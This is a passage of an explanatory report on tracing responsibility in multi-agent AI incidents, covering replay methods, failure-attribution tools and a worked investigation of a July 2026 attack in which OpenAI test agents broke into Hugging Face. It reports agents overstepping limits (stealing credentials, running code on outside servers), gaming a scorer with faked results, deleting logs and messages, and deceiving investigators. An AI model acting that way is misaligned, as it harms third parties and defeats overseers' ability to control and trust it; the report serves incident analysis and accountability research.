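The order of the other two groups is less certain. In the earlier experiment, in which some members could see another's vote, those who were influenced were judged more responsible than those who voted independently. When Hu and colleagues reanalysed the data to allow for differences between participants, this difference was no longer clear in any experiment. In the first experiment, only the difference between influencers and independent voters remained clear, which also weakens the finding that influencers who knew about their influence were judged more responsible than those who did not.

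The ratings are a reason to look closely at A, but they do not show how much of the responsibility A should get. Participants gave everyone fairly high scores, while A's Shapley share is three and a half times C's. The influencers in the voting experiments also cast votes of their own, whereas A had no order to hold. In each experiment, 50 people in the United States answered questions about club members or mechanical gears, so the results may not apply to companies and their AI agents.

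### A cause need not be a culprit

A's buyer can accept these calculations and still object that it asked only for a lower price. A could have haggled or waited, but it chose to recruit other buyers. The instruction was also just one of several but-for causes. The line would have kept running if the supplier had required five holds, or if A's operator had never connected A to the board.

Causation does not establish fault. Chockler and Halpern deliberately leave intentions and alternative actions out of their definitions, and Mu and Najib say they are not trying to formalise moral responsibility. The supplier, the operator and the buyer could all have a degree of 1 even if only one had been careless.

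But the instruction can still have had an effect even though A chose to post. The equation A = I leaves out that choice because it has A post every time it receives the instruction. A real agent might post in 90% of runs or in 5%, and an investigator could estimate the rate by replaying the agent. At either rate, the instruction is a but-for cause of what happened if A would not have posted without it. The rate affects how far the buyer could have expected the post. At 90%, a buyer who knew the figure could hardly blame A's choice, especially since a few extra words in the instruction might have prevented the post. At 5%, the buyer has a much better excuse, and the investigator should ask why the operator allowed A to contact competitors at all.

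Yazdanpanah and colleagues suggest using these shares of responsibility to divide a penalty among the members of a group, but A has no money and, if Porter and colleagues are right, can't be morally or legally responsible. Somebody else would have to pay A's 35% of the supplier's loss, and the Shapley calculation doesn't show how to divide it between the buyer who wrote the instruction and the operator who gave A access to the board.

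## Replaying the agents and using automated attribution tools

Replay shows how often the same instruction would lead to the same outcome. The investigator restores the agents to a saved point, changes one thing and lets them run again.

### A replay of the supplier's day

For the stopped line, the procedure would be:

1. Restore the agents, the message board and the supplier's software to their state just before 09:00, when A's buyer gave the instruction.
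2. Run the day many times with the original instruction.
3. Run it equally often with a different one, such as "Get the price down by Friday, but don't contact other buyers".
4. Compare how often the line stops.

Suppose the line stops in 62 of 100 runs with the original instruction and in 8 of 100 with the new one. The difference is 54 percentage points, and the standard 95% confidence interval is:

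0.54 ± 1.96 × √(0.62 × 0.38/100 + 0.08 × 0.92/100)

The difference is about 43 to 65 points, so the original wording clearly made a stoppage more likely. The formula used earlier for A's readers gives (0.62 − 0.08) / 0.62, or 87%, with an interval of about 74% to 93%. This is the probability that a stoppage under the original instruction would not have happened under the new one, assuming the new one never causes a stoppage itself.

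A handful of runs would prove much less. With five runs of each instruction, the line might stop three times with the original and never with the new one. Even if the wording made no difference, chance would put all three stoppages in the original group one time in twelve.

The investigator needs step 2 because the agents might not repeat themselves even if nothing changed. *ReplayRCA* (2026), a test of tools that diagnose agents' failures, uses a "placebo" for this purpose. It compares the results of the corrected action with those of repeating the agent's original action after the same restart. *Language as Trait, Politeness as Strategy* (2026) similarly replays each day of a social deduction game played by agents, both with one player's speech reworded and without rewording, because the model can give different answers even at temperature 0, the setting with the least randomness. To reduce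 the noise, both versions reuse the stored responses from before the first reworded speech.

*Where Do Multi-Agent Systems Fail?* (2026) adds a third version, which makes the change and then undoes it. If the line stopped in about 62% of these runs too, the investigator could be more confident that the new wording, rather than a side effect of editing the record, made the difference.

### Choosing what to change

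A replay that starts at 09:00 with a new instruction captures everything that follows from it, including B's influence on D. If the investigator restores B at 10:15 and deletes post 17 from its input, the replay tests only that post's effect on B. Pakhomov and Nijkamp (2026) warn in *Attributing Agent Failures to Their History Needs an Executed Counterfactual* that such an edit can create a situation that could never have occurred, such as B seeing C's reply to a post that A never wrote in the edited history.

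*Bridge Evidence* (2026) tests how search results influence an agent by deleting one document at a time from each search's ten results and replaying the agent from that step. An investigator could do the same with the ten posts that B saw.

Besides deletion, Pakhomov and Nijkamp describe replacing a text with an irrelevant one of the same length, or keeping the words and changing their apparent source. They cite an experiment in which models were 23 to 93 percentage points more likely to correct a false claim when it seemed to come from a user, a tool or memory instead of their own reasoning. If B held its order when A made the request but not when a stranger did, the sender's identity would be part of the explanation.

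The investigator can also keep the instruction and let A choose again. *Causal Agent Replay* (2026) does this by sampling a new action from the same agent and measuring how the range of outcomes shifts. If the line stopped much less often in these replays, A's decision to post would have been an unusual response to an ordinary instruction.

### Obstacles to a faithful replay

A saved state may omit something needed to reproduce the original run. Pakhomov and Nijkamp saved 24 states of a simulated environment in which tools sometimes failed at random, and restored five copies of each. The copies of each state always agreed with one another, but they differed from the original run in 9 states when tools failed 5% of the time, and in 20 when tools failed 20% of the time. The saved files did not include the current position in the sequence of random numbers that determined when a tool would fail.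 When the researchers restored that position too, every copy matched the original.

Agreement between copies therefore doesn't prove that a replay is faithful. But the omission never changed the final score, so it might not matter to someone who only wants to know whether the line stopped. The experiment also used a fixed program instead of a language model. With a model that runs on a provider's servers, an investigator may not be able to reproduce a run exactly and may have to compare rates across repeated runs.

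The provider may also have retired the model. Its successor might post more or less often than A did, so replaying the successor would test a different agent. For agents whose internal scores were unavailable, Chidichimo (2026), in *Explaining and interrupting collective misalignment in language model systems*, used another model, Llama 3.3 70B, as a partial substitute to identify the messages that mattered, then deleted them and questioned the original agents again. The agents can't be questioned again once the original model is gone.

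The outside world is harder still to restore. *ReplayRCA* uses a simulated environment that always reacts to the same actions in the same way, and before changing anything it checks that the replay reproduces every recorded response exactly. A real supplier can't take back a price it has quoted. The investigator could feed the agents recorded replies, but if A haggled this time instead of posting, there would be no recorded reply to its offer. Somebody would have to simulate the supplier, and also B if its operator refused to take part, and the result would depend partly on those simulations.

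Costs rise quickly too. If running one agent for a day cost $2, the 200 runs with five agents would cost $2,000. Deleting each of 40 posts in turn, with 100 runs per post, would cost $40,000, and testing all 780 pairs of posts the same way would cost $780,000. Replaying one agent at a time is cheaper. *Cost-Utility Alignment in LLM Agent Trajectories* (2026) describes a method called C3 that fixes the history up to one agent's decision, samples alternative messages or actions for that agent and compares what follows.

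### Programs that name the faulty agent and step

Replay takes a lot of resources, so an investigator first needs to narrow down which agents and steps to replay. AI models can help by reading the logs, as METR's AI analysts did after the Hugging Face attack. In automated failure attribution, a program reads the log of a failed run and names the agent and the step that made it fail.

*Which Agent Causes Task Failures and When?* (Zhang, Yin and colleagues, 2025) introduced Who&When, the first widely used test. It contains 184 failures from 127 multi-agent systems that were trying to answer practical questions. Three experts spent a total of about 84 hours searching the logs for each failure's "decisive error", the earliest mistake whose correction would have turned failure into success. They were unsure about 15–30% of their own answers before they discussed them.

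GPT-4o named the right agent in 53.5% of cases when it received the whole log at once. It was better at finding the right step when it read the log one step at a time, but still found it in only 14.2% of cases. In the longest logs, with 93 to 130 steps, accuracy at finding the step fell to nearly zero.

Missing information explains some of these errors. The Who&When logs contain what the agents wrote but not everything they received. Chen, Wang and colleagues (2026) judged in *Seeing the Whole Elephant* that developers could not reliably identify the cause from such logs in at least 21% of cases. Their benchmark, TraceElephant, has 220 failed runs from three systems and records the inputs, the agents' configuration and the tools they used. A program that could look up individual steps found the right step in 30% of cases with these full records, and in 17% with only the outputs.

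Chen and colleagues also tried replay. Their program picked up to three suspect steps, reran the system up to each one, changed the input to steer the agent away from the suspected mistake, and monitored the next three steps. This raised accuracy to 33%, a considerably smaller gain than they got from recording what the agents read.

Three other methods from 2026 try to get more out of the log itself:

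- **DCFA**, by Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *DCFA*, draws a graph of which steps depended on which, then asks a model to imagine correcting steps near the main suspect. It needs to know the right answer to the original task.
- **EMFA**, by Liao, Zhai and colleagues (2026), in *Error-Propagation Modeling for Failure Attribution in LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems*, follows an error from step to step and does not need the right answer.
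- **ASCon**, by Jiang, Ran and colleagues (2026), in *ASCon*, is a small model trained on 3,208 labelled runs. It considers each step together with its neighbours and the past behaviour of the agent that took it.

Newer general models have largely caught up with these methods. In *A Mechanistic Study of Automated Failure Attribution in LLM-based Agentic Systems*, Zheng, Wu and colleagues (2026) gave Who&When logs to recent models with a plain prompt. Claude Opus 5 scored about as well as EMFA running on the much older GPT-4o. The reported percentages are consistent with test sets of only 63 and 28 cases, so small differences in score mean little.

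The table gives separate Who&When scores, where available, for short logs from automatically assembled teams and longer logs from a team that people designed.

| Method | Test | Right agent | Right step |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o (Zhang and colleagues) | Who&When, average | 53.5% | 14.2% |
| DCFA, average of six models (Wang and colleagues) | Who&When, short / long | – | 44.8% / 20.7% |
| EMFA (Liao and colleagues) | Who&When, short / long | 66.7% / 74.1% | 50.0% / 32.8% |
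| Claude Opus 5 (Zheng and colleagues) | Who&When, short / long | 66.7% / 82.1% | 50.8% / 35.7% |
| ASCon (Jiang and colleagues) | TracerTraj, the source of its training data | 81.0% | 63.3% |
| ASCon, without further training | Who&When | 45.7% | 20.1% |
| Outputs only (Chen and colleagues) | TraceElephant | 54% | 17% |
| Full records | TraceElephant | 66% | 30% |
| Full records and replay | TraceElephant | 67% | 33% |

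ASCon performs worse on unfamiliar logs, so a trained tool may be less reliable on a new kind of incident. ASCon's suggestions can still help a larger model. When Jiang and colleagues gave them to DeepSeek-V4-Pro, the model's accuracy at finding the step on Who&When rose from 22% to 43%.

### How EMFA finds an error

Suppose one of the five companies asks its own team of agents what 600 bolts will cost. A search agent finds a price of €4 for a box of ten but reports it as the price of one bolt. A second agent multiplies €4 by 600, and a third gives the buyer a total of €2,400 instead of €240. EMFA would analyse the log in five stages:

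1. It works out from the question what a successful answer must contain, then looks back through the last five steps for the final answer. Here that is the €2,400.
2. It divides the log into subtasks and draws an arrow from each step that produced information to the steps that used it.
3. It follows the arrows back from the final answer, then goes forward again and labels where an error entered, passed on or disappeared. The error enters with the search agent's report, and the multiplication passes it on. EMFA also looks for loops in which agents keep trying the same thing without progress.
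4. It selects up to two suspects from the path of the error and two from the loops.
5. It asks a model whether a minimal correction of each suspect step would have saved the run. Correcting the search agent's report would have, so EMFA names that agent and step.

Without the search for loops, EMFA's accuracy at finding the step in the shorter logs fell from 50.0% to 33.3%.

In its last stage, EMFA has a model imagine the correction without running any agent again. Pakhomov and Nijkamp object that nobody can tell from a finished transcript whether something caused the failure or merely accompanied it. The objection also applies to the Who&When answers, which come from experts who read the logs. A high score shows that a program's answers match those of the experts, who may be wrong about what would have happened. Who&When Pro, a later benchmark that Pakhomov and Nijkamp describe, has firmer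 answers because its makers replayed the start of each run and inserted an error themselves.

### From a faulty step to an instruction

All these benchmarks use small teams with one task and one principal, and every run in them failed, so they never test whether a program can correctly report that no agent made a mistake. On the day the supplier's line stopped, A may have done its job well and lowered the price, and B and C may have done nothing their own buyers would object to. DCFA could not begin to analyze this case, because there is no right answer to compare with the outcome.

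Searching for a single decisive error is also doubtful when the agents all belong to one team. Kim and colleagues (2026) found in *Rethinking Failure Attribution in Multi-Agent Systems* that failures often have several plausible explanations. They attribute much of the models' apparent weakness at finding the cause to benchmarks that accept only one explanation.

The answer also depends on the rule for assigning blame. If a later agent was supposed to check for mistakes and missed one, TraceElephant blames that agent rather than the one that made the mistake. Under that rule, the blame could shift from A to a supplier's employee who was supposed to review automatic stops. Wang and colleagues warn against using DCFA as an automated judge of accountability, and say it should assist human analysts.

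To name an instruction instead of a faulty step, a tool would have to:

- start from an outcome, such as the stopped line, instead of a failed task
- combine the logs of several companies and follow read events between them
- treat each buyer's instruction and each operator's system prompt as a possible cause
- be able to return several causes, or none
- check its answer by replaying the agents from before the instruction, with a plausible alternative in its place
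- pass tests on groups where researchers had planted an instruction, and on groups that reached the same outcome without one.

Some existing work covers parts of this list. *AgentSentry* (2026), a defence against prompt injection, replays an agent with its user's instruction intact or masked, and with the material it has read intact or cleaned. If B still held its order when its buyer's instruction was masked, but did not when A's request was removed from the board, the request would be the better explanation. *Semantic Cooperative Games for Contribution Attribution in LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) traces ideas rather than exact words from one agent to another, and tests the links by removing an idea and replaying the agent that received it. This could help when agents reword a request.

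Chidichimo's Collective Dependence Analysis comes closest to tracing a collective action, and it does not need a failed task. It examines one agent's decision and calculates two numbers for each message i that the agent had read:

necessity = h(M) − h(M without i)

sufficiency = h(i alone) − h(no messages)

M is the full set of messages, and h measures how strongly the agent favours the action over an alternative. If F's backup post had appeared alongside A's, either one alone would have been enough to cause the action, so removing just one would not have stopped it. The analysis therefore also tests combinations of up to eight shortlisted messages to find the smallest group whose removal stops the action.

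Chidichimo tested a method for selecting the messages that led an agent to break a rule, using 1,670 constructed conversations. Deleting the selected messages reduced the violation rate from 93% to 6%. When three interchangeable messages supported the violation, deleting only the most necessary one left the rate at 99%, while deleting the selected group reduced it to 10%. This redundancy was also common when agents wrote their own messages, appearing in 61% of 485 cases in which an agent had switched off a log it was supposed to keep running.

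The method was better at stopping an action than at finding everyone who contributed to it. On tasks that Chidichimo had not used to develop it, the method identified exactly the right messages in 65% of cases where either of two messages was enough to cause the action, but in none of the four cases where three messages were all needed. These conversations had at most 50 messages, whereas the agents in the Hugging Face incident exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files.

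The analysis also leaves each agent's fixed instructions unchanged, so an investigator can use it to trace B's hold to A's post but not to A's buyer. To reach the buyer, the investigator would have to replay A with a different instruction. Tracing D's hold to the buyer would take three analyses, one each for D, B and A. If each were right 65% of the time and their errors were independent, all three would be right only about 27% of the time.

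## A worked investigation: the July 2026 attack on Hugging Face

In July 2026, OpenAI agents that were supposed to be taking a test broke into Hugging Face's production systems. OpenAI was the principal and operator of every agent involved, so investigators did not have to work out whose agent had recruited whose. Their problem was that nobody at OpenAI had told an agent to attack Hugging Face. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) describes "dangerous actions that no human directed".

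### How the attack developed

The test, ExploitGym, measures how well a model can exploit flaws in software. In each task, the agent is given one vulnerability and has to use it to retrieve a hidden piece of data called a flag. To measure the models' full ability, OpenAI ran the test without the safeguards that normally block hacking. Some agents had budgets large enough to work for days.

OpenAI meant each agent to work alone, but about 1,200 used a message board that agents had improvised on an internal server for software packages, and about 700 joined the attack. The times below are in UTC and come from Wijk and colleagues, the investigators from METR and Redwood Research. The names "founder", "coordinator" and "finder" replace the agents' own long handles.

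| Time | Event |
|---|---|
| 7 July, about 21:00 | The first agents in the investigators' data start their tasks |
| 8 July, by 17:00 | Some agents exchange messages on an early board |
| 8 July, about 23:00 | The founder asks for help on what becomes the main board |
| 9 July, about 08:00 | The founder looks for Hugging Face credentials and asks the board |
| 9 July, about 09:00 | The coordinator, which has the same task, takes over the founder's notes |
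| 10 July, about 09:40 | The finder discovers working credentials on the internet and posts them |
| 11 July, about 04:40 | The finder gets a Hugging Face server to reveal internal files |
| 11 July, 06:00 to noon | Hundreds of agents switch to the attack |
| 11 July, about 16:00 | An agent runs its own commands on a Hugging Face server |
| 12 July, about 01:30 | A large share of the agents stop at the same moment |
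| 13 July | Hugging Face shuts out the rest |

Nobody has explained publicly why so many agents stopped at once on 12 July. The agents had not discussed any shared deadline, so Wijk and colleagues think an outside process probably killed them.

About 95% of the agents in the attack ran on a research model that OpenAI did not intend to release, and about 5% on GPT-5.6 Sol, which was already public. By the afternoon of 11 July, roughly 60% of the messages and files on the board were about the attack. OpenAI found that the agents ran code on 41 of Hugging Face's data-processing workers, accessed some internal data and downloaded four private code repositories.

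OpenAI dates the first write to the board to 16:01 on 8 July, seven hours before the founder's request for help. According to Wijk and colleagues, the founder learned to create folders on the server about seven hours before it used a folder's name to send a message. OpenAI may have counted the first folder as the first write, while the outside investigators counted the first message, so both times may be right.

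Agents at OpenAI had improvised message boards before. On 12 May, an agent in a training run left a note on the same kind of server asking others for a missing file. An internal team noticed such activity in late May. On 27 June, responders linked an alert to an ExploitGym run that was using the server as a message board, but on-call staff told them they did not need to stop it. The server failed on 4 July under the agents' traffic, and OpenAI replaced it two days later, which erased the old messages. The tests resumed on 7 July.

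### Connecting the attack to OpenAI

Hugging Face had to investigate without knowing who the attacker was. When it announced the intrusion on 16 July, it knew that autonomous agents were responsible but not which model they used, according to its *Security incident disclosure* (2026). It had run AI analysts over more than 17,000 logged events. Commercial models refused the work because the logs contained real attack commands, so the company used GLM-5.2, which it could run on its own computers.

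Hugging Face published a fuller reconstruction, *Anatomy of a Frontier Lab Agent Intrusion* (2026), on 27 July. It covers about 17,600 actions in some 6,280 clusters, from 02:28 on 9 July to 14:14 on 13 July, as quoted in *A technical timeline of the July 2026 attack on Hugging Face*. The busiest day was 11 July, with 7,677 actions, according to noze's *Hugging Face publishes the technical timeline of the intrusion*. Such a log can show in detail what the attackers did to Hugging Face but not what they had read on OpenAI's board beforehand, so Hugging Face could not have traced the attack to an instruction by itself.

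OpenAI made the connection by comparing evidence with Hugging Face. On 19 July, a monitoring tool flagged unusual account activity inside OpenAI. The next day, responders found Hugging Face credentials among files that agents had stored in an outside account, and contacted Hugging Face. Hugging Face had already replaced two of the credentials while responding to the break-in, and had also found the name of OpenAI's package server and the same outside account. Together, these matches made coincidence unlikely. A single stolen credential would have been weaker evidence, because it could have passed between many people.

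### Finding the author of each message

Wijk and colleagues spent six days at OpenAI and worked from two main sources. The first was a copy of the board with about 1.2 million entries, most of them fragments of files. Reassembled, the entries came to roughly 6,000 files and 63,000 messages. The second was a set of about 1,300 transcripts of the agents' actions and chains of thought, which often ran to millions of tokens each.

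To check how complete the transcripts were, the investigators drew 100 messages at random and had AI analysts search for the action that produced each one. The analysts found the exact action for 93 messages. For six more they found only the likely author, usually because a transcript ended too early or had lost a stretch when the agent's computer was reset. They found no author for the last one. Finding authors for 99 of 100 messages gives a 95% confidence interval of about 95% to nearly 100% for the share of all messages whose authors are in the data. Because some transcripts have gaps, Wijk and colleagues estimate that they could see a slightly lower share of the agents' board activity, just over 90%.

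The first datasets were much less complete. On their second visit, the investigators had about 285 transcripts, which OpenAI had selected by searching for signs of the intrusion. These held only about 30% of the relevant activity. Gaps that large matter most when an investigator is following a chain of messages from agent to agent. If each author independently has a 30% chance of being in the data, all three authors in a chain of three messages will be there only 2.7% of the time. If each has a 93% chance, all three will be there 80% of the time.

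Searching for signs of intrusion also tends to miss an agent that sent others toward Hugging Face without attacking it. For the third visit, OpenAI instead selected transcripts that mentioned the board's location. This larger set helped the investigators correct at least one basic mistake. They had thought a recurring word in the messages was the name of a project phase, and now realised that it was the name of an agent, usually the coordinator.

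### Reconstructing times and influence

The transcripts gave approximate times for the start and end of each run but not for the actions in between. An agent sometimes saw the real time, for example when it ran a command that printed the date. Wijk and colleagues used these moments as fixed points and spread the other steps evenly between them:

t = t₀ + (k/n)(t₁ − t₀)

Here t₀ and t₁ are two known times, n is the number of steps from one to the other, and k is the step's position counted from t₀. If an agent saw the clock at 09:00 and again 20 steps later at 09:10, the fifth step after 09:00 gets the time 09:02:30.

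They tested the method by hiding a known time and estimating it from the known times around it. Over about 139,000 trials, the median error was 12 seconds, and 99.8% of the estimates were within five minutes. That is precise enough to order most messages and replies. But known times tend to cluster, so the test mostly measured cases where other known times were close by. Near the start or end of a run, or where an agent rarely saw the time, an estimate can be hours off. The worst error in the trials was about nine hours.

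To measure influence, the investigators needed something like the read events described earlier, with a mark for each change of plan. They had GPT-5.6 Sol pick out the most important messages that each agent read and rate, from 1 to 5, how far each one changed what the agent did. They then squared the ratings and added them up. A message that two agents rated 5 and one rated 2 would score 25 + 25 + 4 = 54, more than a message that changed fifty agents' behaviour only at the lowest level. (The agents did not give the ratings themselves. The model inferred them from the transcripts.)

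Weighting messages by importance changes how much of the board's activity appears to concern Hugging Face. At 16:00 on 11 July, most messages on the board concerned Hugging Face, but among those with the highest importance the share was about 90%. The highest-scoring post over the whole period was a bundle of code for an unrelated project, in which agents hoped to replace the programs they had to attack with easier ones.

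A model assigned these scores by reading finished transcripts. A high score is evidence that a message influenced the agent that read it, but nobody tested this by removing the message and running the agent again, so Pakhomov and Nijkamp's objection applies.

### Weak points in the record

At least 96 transcripts, about 7% of the total, contained results that the agents had faked. The agents were trying to fool the automated scorer. The cases that Wijk and colleagues found were small, obvious trials, and they might have missed a more skilful forgery. Their search even missed the founder's own trial, which they knew about from other work. That trial gives little reason to doubt the founder's request for Hugging Face credentials, however, because it came hours after the request, once another agent had announced a method on the afternoon of 9 July.

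Names on the board were easy to confuse. Early on 13 July, an agent admitted that it had accidentally posted as another, and some agents then began signing their messages. By the end of that day, 19 agents had published keys and signed a total of 429 messages. The messages that bear on the origin of the attack are all older and unsigned. The investigators could still rely on the names in most cases, because they could match almost any message to the transcript of the agent that wrote it.

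OpenAI copied the board on 20 July, a day after agents gained control of the computers it ran on. Wijk and colleagues saw agents try to delete messages and fail, but had no transcripts from 19 July. Agents also passed some messages through channels that the copy does not include.

The most serious limitation was the investigators' dependence on AI analysts, which made mistakes. One missed a large amount of data while preparing a chart, and another invented differences between two sets of transcripts. Analysts also tended to adopt the point of view of the agent they were reading about. One described an agent's malicious change to Hugging Face's code without making clear that the description accompanying the change was deceptive. All the analysts ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, which had taken part in the attack, and the investigators could not rule out that it had lied to them. The investigators spent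 about $400,000 worth of free computing credits on this work and believed they could not have finished it in the time available without AI.

### Five candidate origins

An investigator could start the story of the attack at several points. The table gives the timing and content of each.

| Candidate | Date | Who produced it | What it asked for |
|---|---|---|---|
| Evaluation tasks | From 7 July | OpenAI | Exploit a program through one specified vulnerability |
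| First help message | 8 July, about 23:00 | The founder | Ideas for solving its own task |
| Credentials request | 9 July, about 08:00 | The founder | Access to a restricted dataset on Hugging Face |
| Coordinator's assignments | From 9 July | The coordinator | Mostly ways to make cheating look legitimate |
| Training | Before July | OpenAI | No specific request, but rewards for working with other agents |

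Only the tasks are originating instructions in the sense used here, because only they came from a principal. The messages and assignments came from agents, and training shapes how an agent tends to respond to any instruction it later receives.

### The evaluation tasks

Nearly every agent in the attack had started with an ExploitGym task. The instructions told it to use only the specified vulnerability and warned that any other approach would fail. Read literally, these instructions ruled out the attack, and some agents understood this. One reasoned that "the user only authorizes target server, not HF infra".

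Many of the tasks, however, could not be done as instructed. In OpenAI's own tests, no model had ever produced a correct answer to 198 of the 898 tasks, or 22%. Those tasks made up 93% of the ones that agents discussed on the board. An unsolved task was therefore about 47 times as likely to come up there as a solved one:

(0.93 / 198) ÷ (0.07 / 700) ≈ 47

ExploitGym estimates that 30–40% of the tasks are impossible to solve by the intended route. The two figures are compatible because OpenAI's scorer accepted a correct flag however the agent obtained it.

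Agents first looked for another way because their tasks were impossible. Within hours, agents on the board had worked out how to compute the flags and could have submitted them for full marks. They held back because they had read the paper on ExploitGym and believed that a scorer would check their transcripts for the intended method. OpenAI had not set up such a check, but much of the agents' later work, including the attack, was an effort to learn about or deceive the scorer they imagined.

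The tasks also affected agents very differently. OpenAI launched at least tens of thousands of agents, and 1,200 of them used the main board. If there were 20,000 agents, that is 6%. A company might regard a 6% risk as remote when it gives such a task to one agent, but if it gives the task to 20,000, it should expect about 1,200 cases, even before the agents begin to influence one another.

After the incident, OpenAI measured how often a model compromised computer systems outside its ExploitGym task. The rate could fall by a factor of more than 100 when the model ran with ChatGPT's usual software and system prompt. This suggests that the test conditions mattered, but because the software and the prompt changed together, the comparison cannot isolate the effect of the prompt's wording.

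The record strongly supports the tasks as a but-for cause of the attack. Without them, the agents would have had no scorer to investigate and no reason to want Hugging Face's data. But nothing in the record supports the idea that the agents were carrying out the tasks' instructions when they attacked.

### The first help message

The founder had concluded that its bug could not reveal the flag, because the program threw away the output that the bug affected. It had noticed other agents using the same server, and it created a folder with this name:

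`zzHELP_PHASEONE_ARV010841_NO_CONSUMER_SEEK_IDEA`

Three hours later, 53 agents had posted 1,188 messages. Investigators can identify with confidence who wrote the first message, and the growth of the board around it is well documented. The evidence strongly supports that message as the origin of the main board.

The founding of this board does little to explain why agents communicated at all. Other agents had set up a different board about five hours earlier, which the founder did not know about. Agents had also built boards in May and June, some of them during the training of the research model that later drove the attack. They invented smaller conventions more than once too. One agent set up a personal mailbox on the board on the evening of 9 July, and about five hours later another apparently had the same idea independently.

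With so many agents, a rare idea is likely to occur to at least one of them. If each of 20,000 agents independently had a 1 in 10,000 chance of starting a board, the probability that at least one would start one is 1 − 0.9999²⁰⁰⁰⁰, or about 86%.

The early board therefore resembles F's backup post in the supplier example. If the founder had stayed silent, agents might have gathered on the early board instead, which would make the founder's message a preempting cause rather than a but-for cause. But the early board never became popular, and nobody knows whether it would have grown without a competitor. In either case, the founder asked for technical ideas and did not mention Hugging Face, so a reader could have answered the message in full without attacking anyone.

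### The request for credentials

The founder's next relevant message came much closer to the attack. At about 08:00 on 9 July, the founder identified a restricted dataset on Hugging Face with records of another model taking a similar test. It wondered whether the board had any Hugging Face credentials and posted about this. Some agents then began to look.

The finder posted working credentials nearly 26 hours later. Wijk and colleagues connected the two events through a line in the finder's reasoning, where it wrote that it needed to report at once to "MARB". They concluded that the finder had probably received the job from an agent called MARB051. They added this detail after leaving OpenAI's offices and could not check it against the transcripts. The chain runs from the founder to the board, then probably through MARB051 to the finder.

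The founder may also not have been the first to think of Hugging Face. OpenAI reports that agents were already trying to fetch material from the site on 8 July, and that later that day some posted requests for public files there. Asking for public files is a smaller step than asking for somebody's credentials, but it shows that agents were interested in the site before the founder's request. In May, agents in training had used credentials that other people had accidentally published to search Hugging Face for a missing file. OpenAI has no evidence that this May activity, in an unrelated workload, led to the July attack, but it shows that agents could arrive at the idea separately.

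(The two accounts also differ on what the finder discovered. OpenAI counts 14 credentials, while Wijk and colleagues mention two working ones. Nothing in the question of origin turns on the number.)

Credentials alone were not enough to draw in most of the board's agents. Through 10 July, agents requested access to datasets, ran into obstacles and tried to get round them. On 11 July, only about 20% of the board's agents were still taking part when one of them confirmed that Hugging Face's servers would reveal internal files. The share then rose to over 90%. In between, another agent posted that it had reproduced the discovery, and MARB051 issued an alert, dropped its earlier project and set up a place on the board to organise the attack.

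So the founder's request is the best candidate for the text that started the search for credentials, and the evidence for this is moderate. The evidence that it caused 700 agents to participate is much weaker, because the posts of 11 July affected them more directly, and those posts depended on a discovery that the founder had not asked for.

### The coordinator's assignments

An investigator looking for a ringleader would probably pick the coordinator. It had the same task as the founder but a much larger budget, and it gave out hundreds of assignments after the founder sent it a file of notes. Wijk and colleagues estimate that it wrote about 10% of all assignments on the board while it was active, with its share falling from nearly 20% on 9 July to about 5% on 11 July.

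The coordinator's reach was wider than those shares suggest, because agents passed on parts of their assignments. Wijk and colleagues found that 9 of 30 randomly chosen agents had at some point received work that traced back to the coordinator. With such a small sample, the true share could be anywhere from about 17% to 48%.

These are the closest thing in the case to a delegation chain, although the coordinator had no authority over anyone. Most of them did not lead to the attack. The coordinator's goal was to replace the target programs, alter transcripts or interfere with the scoring, and it did not prioritize the search for credentials, which the founder had begun before the coordinator arrived. Once the attack was under way, the coordinator assigned some related work in case Hugging Face's computers were connected to the test. When agents reported no sign of a connection, it seemed to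 stop pursuing the idea.

Agents other than the coordinator led the attack. The one that first ran commands on Hugging Face's servers became an important organiser, and AI analysts identified eleven main coordinators in all. The record supports the view that the coordinator was a major organiser of the work from which the attack grew, but there is little evidence that it started the attack. It kept hundreds of agents busy on the board, which may have made them easier for others to redirect.

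An investigator who had only the record of assignments might have reached the opposite conclusion, because the coordinator wrote a great many messages, used a name similar to the founder's and stood above many other agents in the tree of delegated tasks. The investigator would have to read what the assignments were for to see that this prominence was less incriminating than it looked.

### Training to collaborate

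The messages would have had little effect on agents that ignored strangers. OpenAI trains its models to work with other agents through an official tool, and it trained the research model specifically for collaboration and persistence. In rare cases during training, agents without the tool found their own ways to communicate and received a reward for the result. OpenAI believes this habit began as a generalisation from training with the official tool.

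Its evidence comes from a retrospective review of one training run that contributed to the research model. The overall rate of unauthorised communication stayed roughly level, but serious cases, such as agents sharing data, rose sharply. Training that rewards a behaviour could plausibly explain such a rise. But the same run changed the model in other ways, including making it more inclined to probe its surroundings, and OpenAI has not published a comparison with a model trained without the collaboration training.

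The research model's 95% share of the attackers is weaker evidence than it seems, because an investigator also needs to know how many agents OpenAI launched on each model to calculate how likely each model's agents were to join. If OpenAI had launched equal numbers on both, the share would show that agents on the research model were much more likely to join.

Outsiders have not tested OpenAI's explanation. OpenAI limited the outside review to 7–13 July, according to Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026). The review's formal period began on 26 June, but almost all the transcripts were from 7 July or later, and the agreed questions did not cover training. Training remains a plausible but untested background cause. It would explain why the agents were receptive to one another, but not why they chose Hugging Face.

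### Why agents joined on 11 July

If one message had commanded the attack, we would expect many agents to have joined because somebody told them to. Wijk and colleagues had AI analysts classify the reasons for joining in the transcripts of 100 agents that joined in the busiest hour, between about 08:00 and 09:00 on 11 July. An agent could have several reasons.

| Reason | Agents out of 100 |
|---|---|
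| Information about the scorer, or access to it | 97 |
| A solution to the task, or records of earlier attempts | 89 |
| Shared infrastructure or credentials | 66 |
| Opportunistic exploration | 44 |
| A direct assignment or division of labour | 25 |
| Resetting the program they had to attack | 25 |
| Helping other agents | 21 |

The investigators did not have time to check these labels in detail, but even many errors would probably not reverse the gap between 97 and 25. Most of the agents seem to have joined because the attack offered something they already wanted, and they wanted it because of their tasks and their shared mistake about the scorer.

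That doesn't make them independent. An agent could learn from the board that Hugging Face was open to attack, and could download what it needed for the attack there. In many cases, agents seem to have got their goal from their task and the opportunity to pursue it from the board. "Recruitment" in the strict sense fits the 25 with assignments better than it fits the rest.

The figure of 21 for helping others is surprisingly low, given the investigators' conclusion that agents were inclined to help their "peers". Agents may have acted on this inclination without writing it down when they joined, or the analysts may have missed it. The investigators also based their conclusion on other projects, in which agents risked failing their own tasks to gather information for the others.

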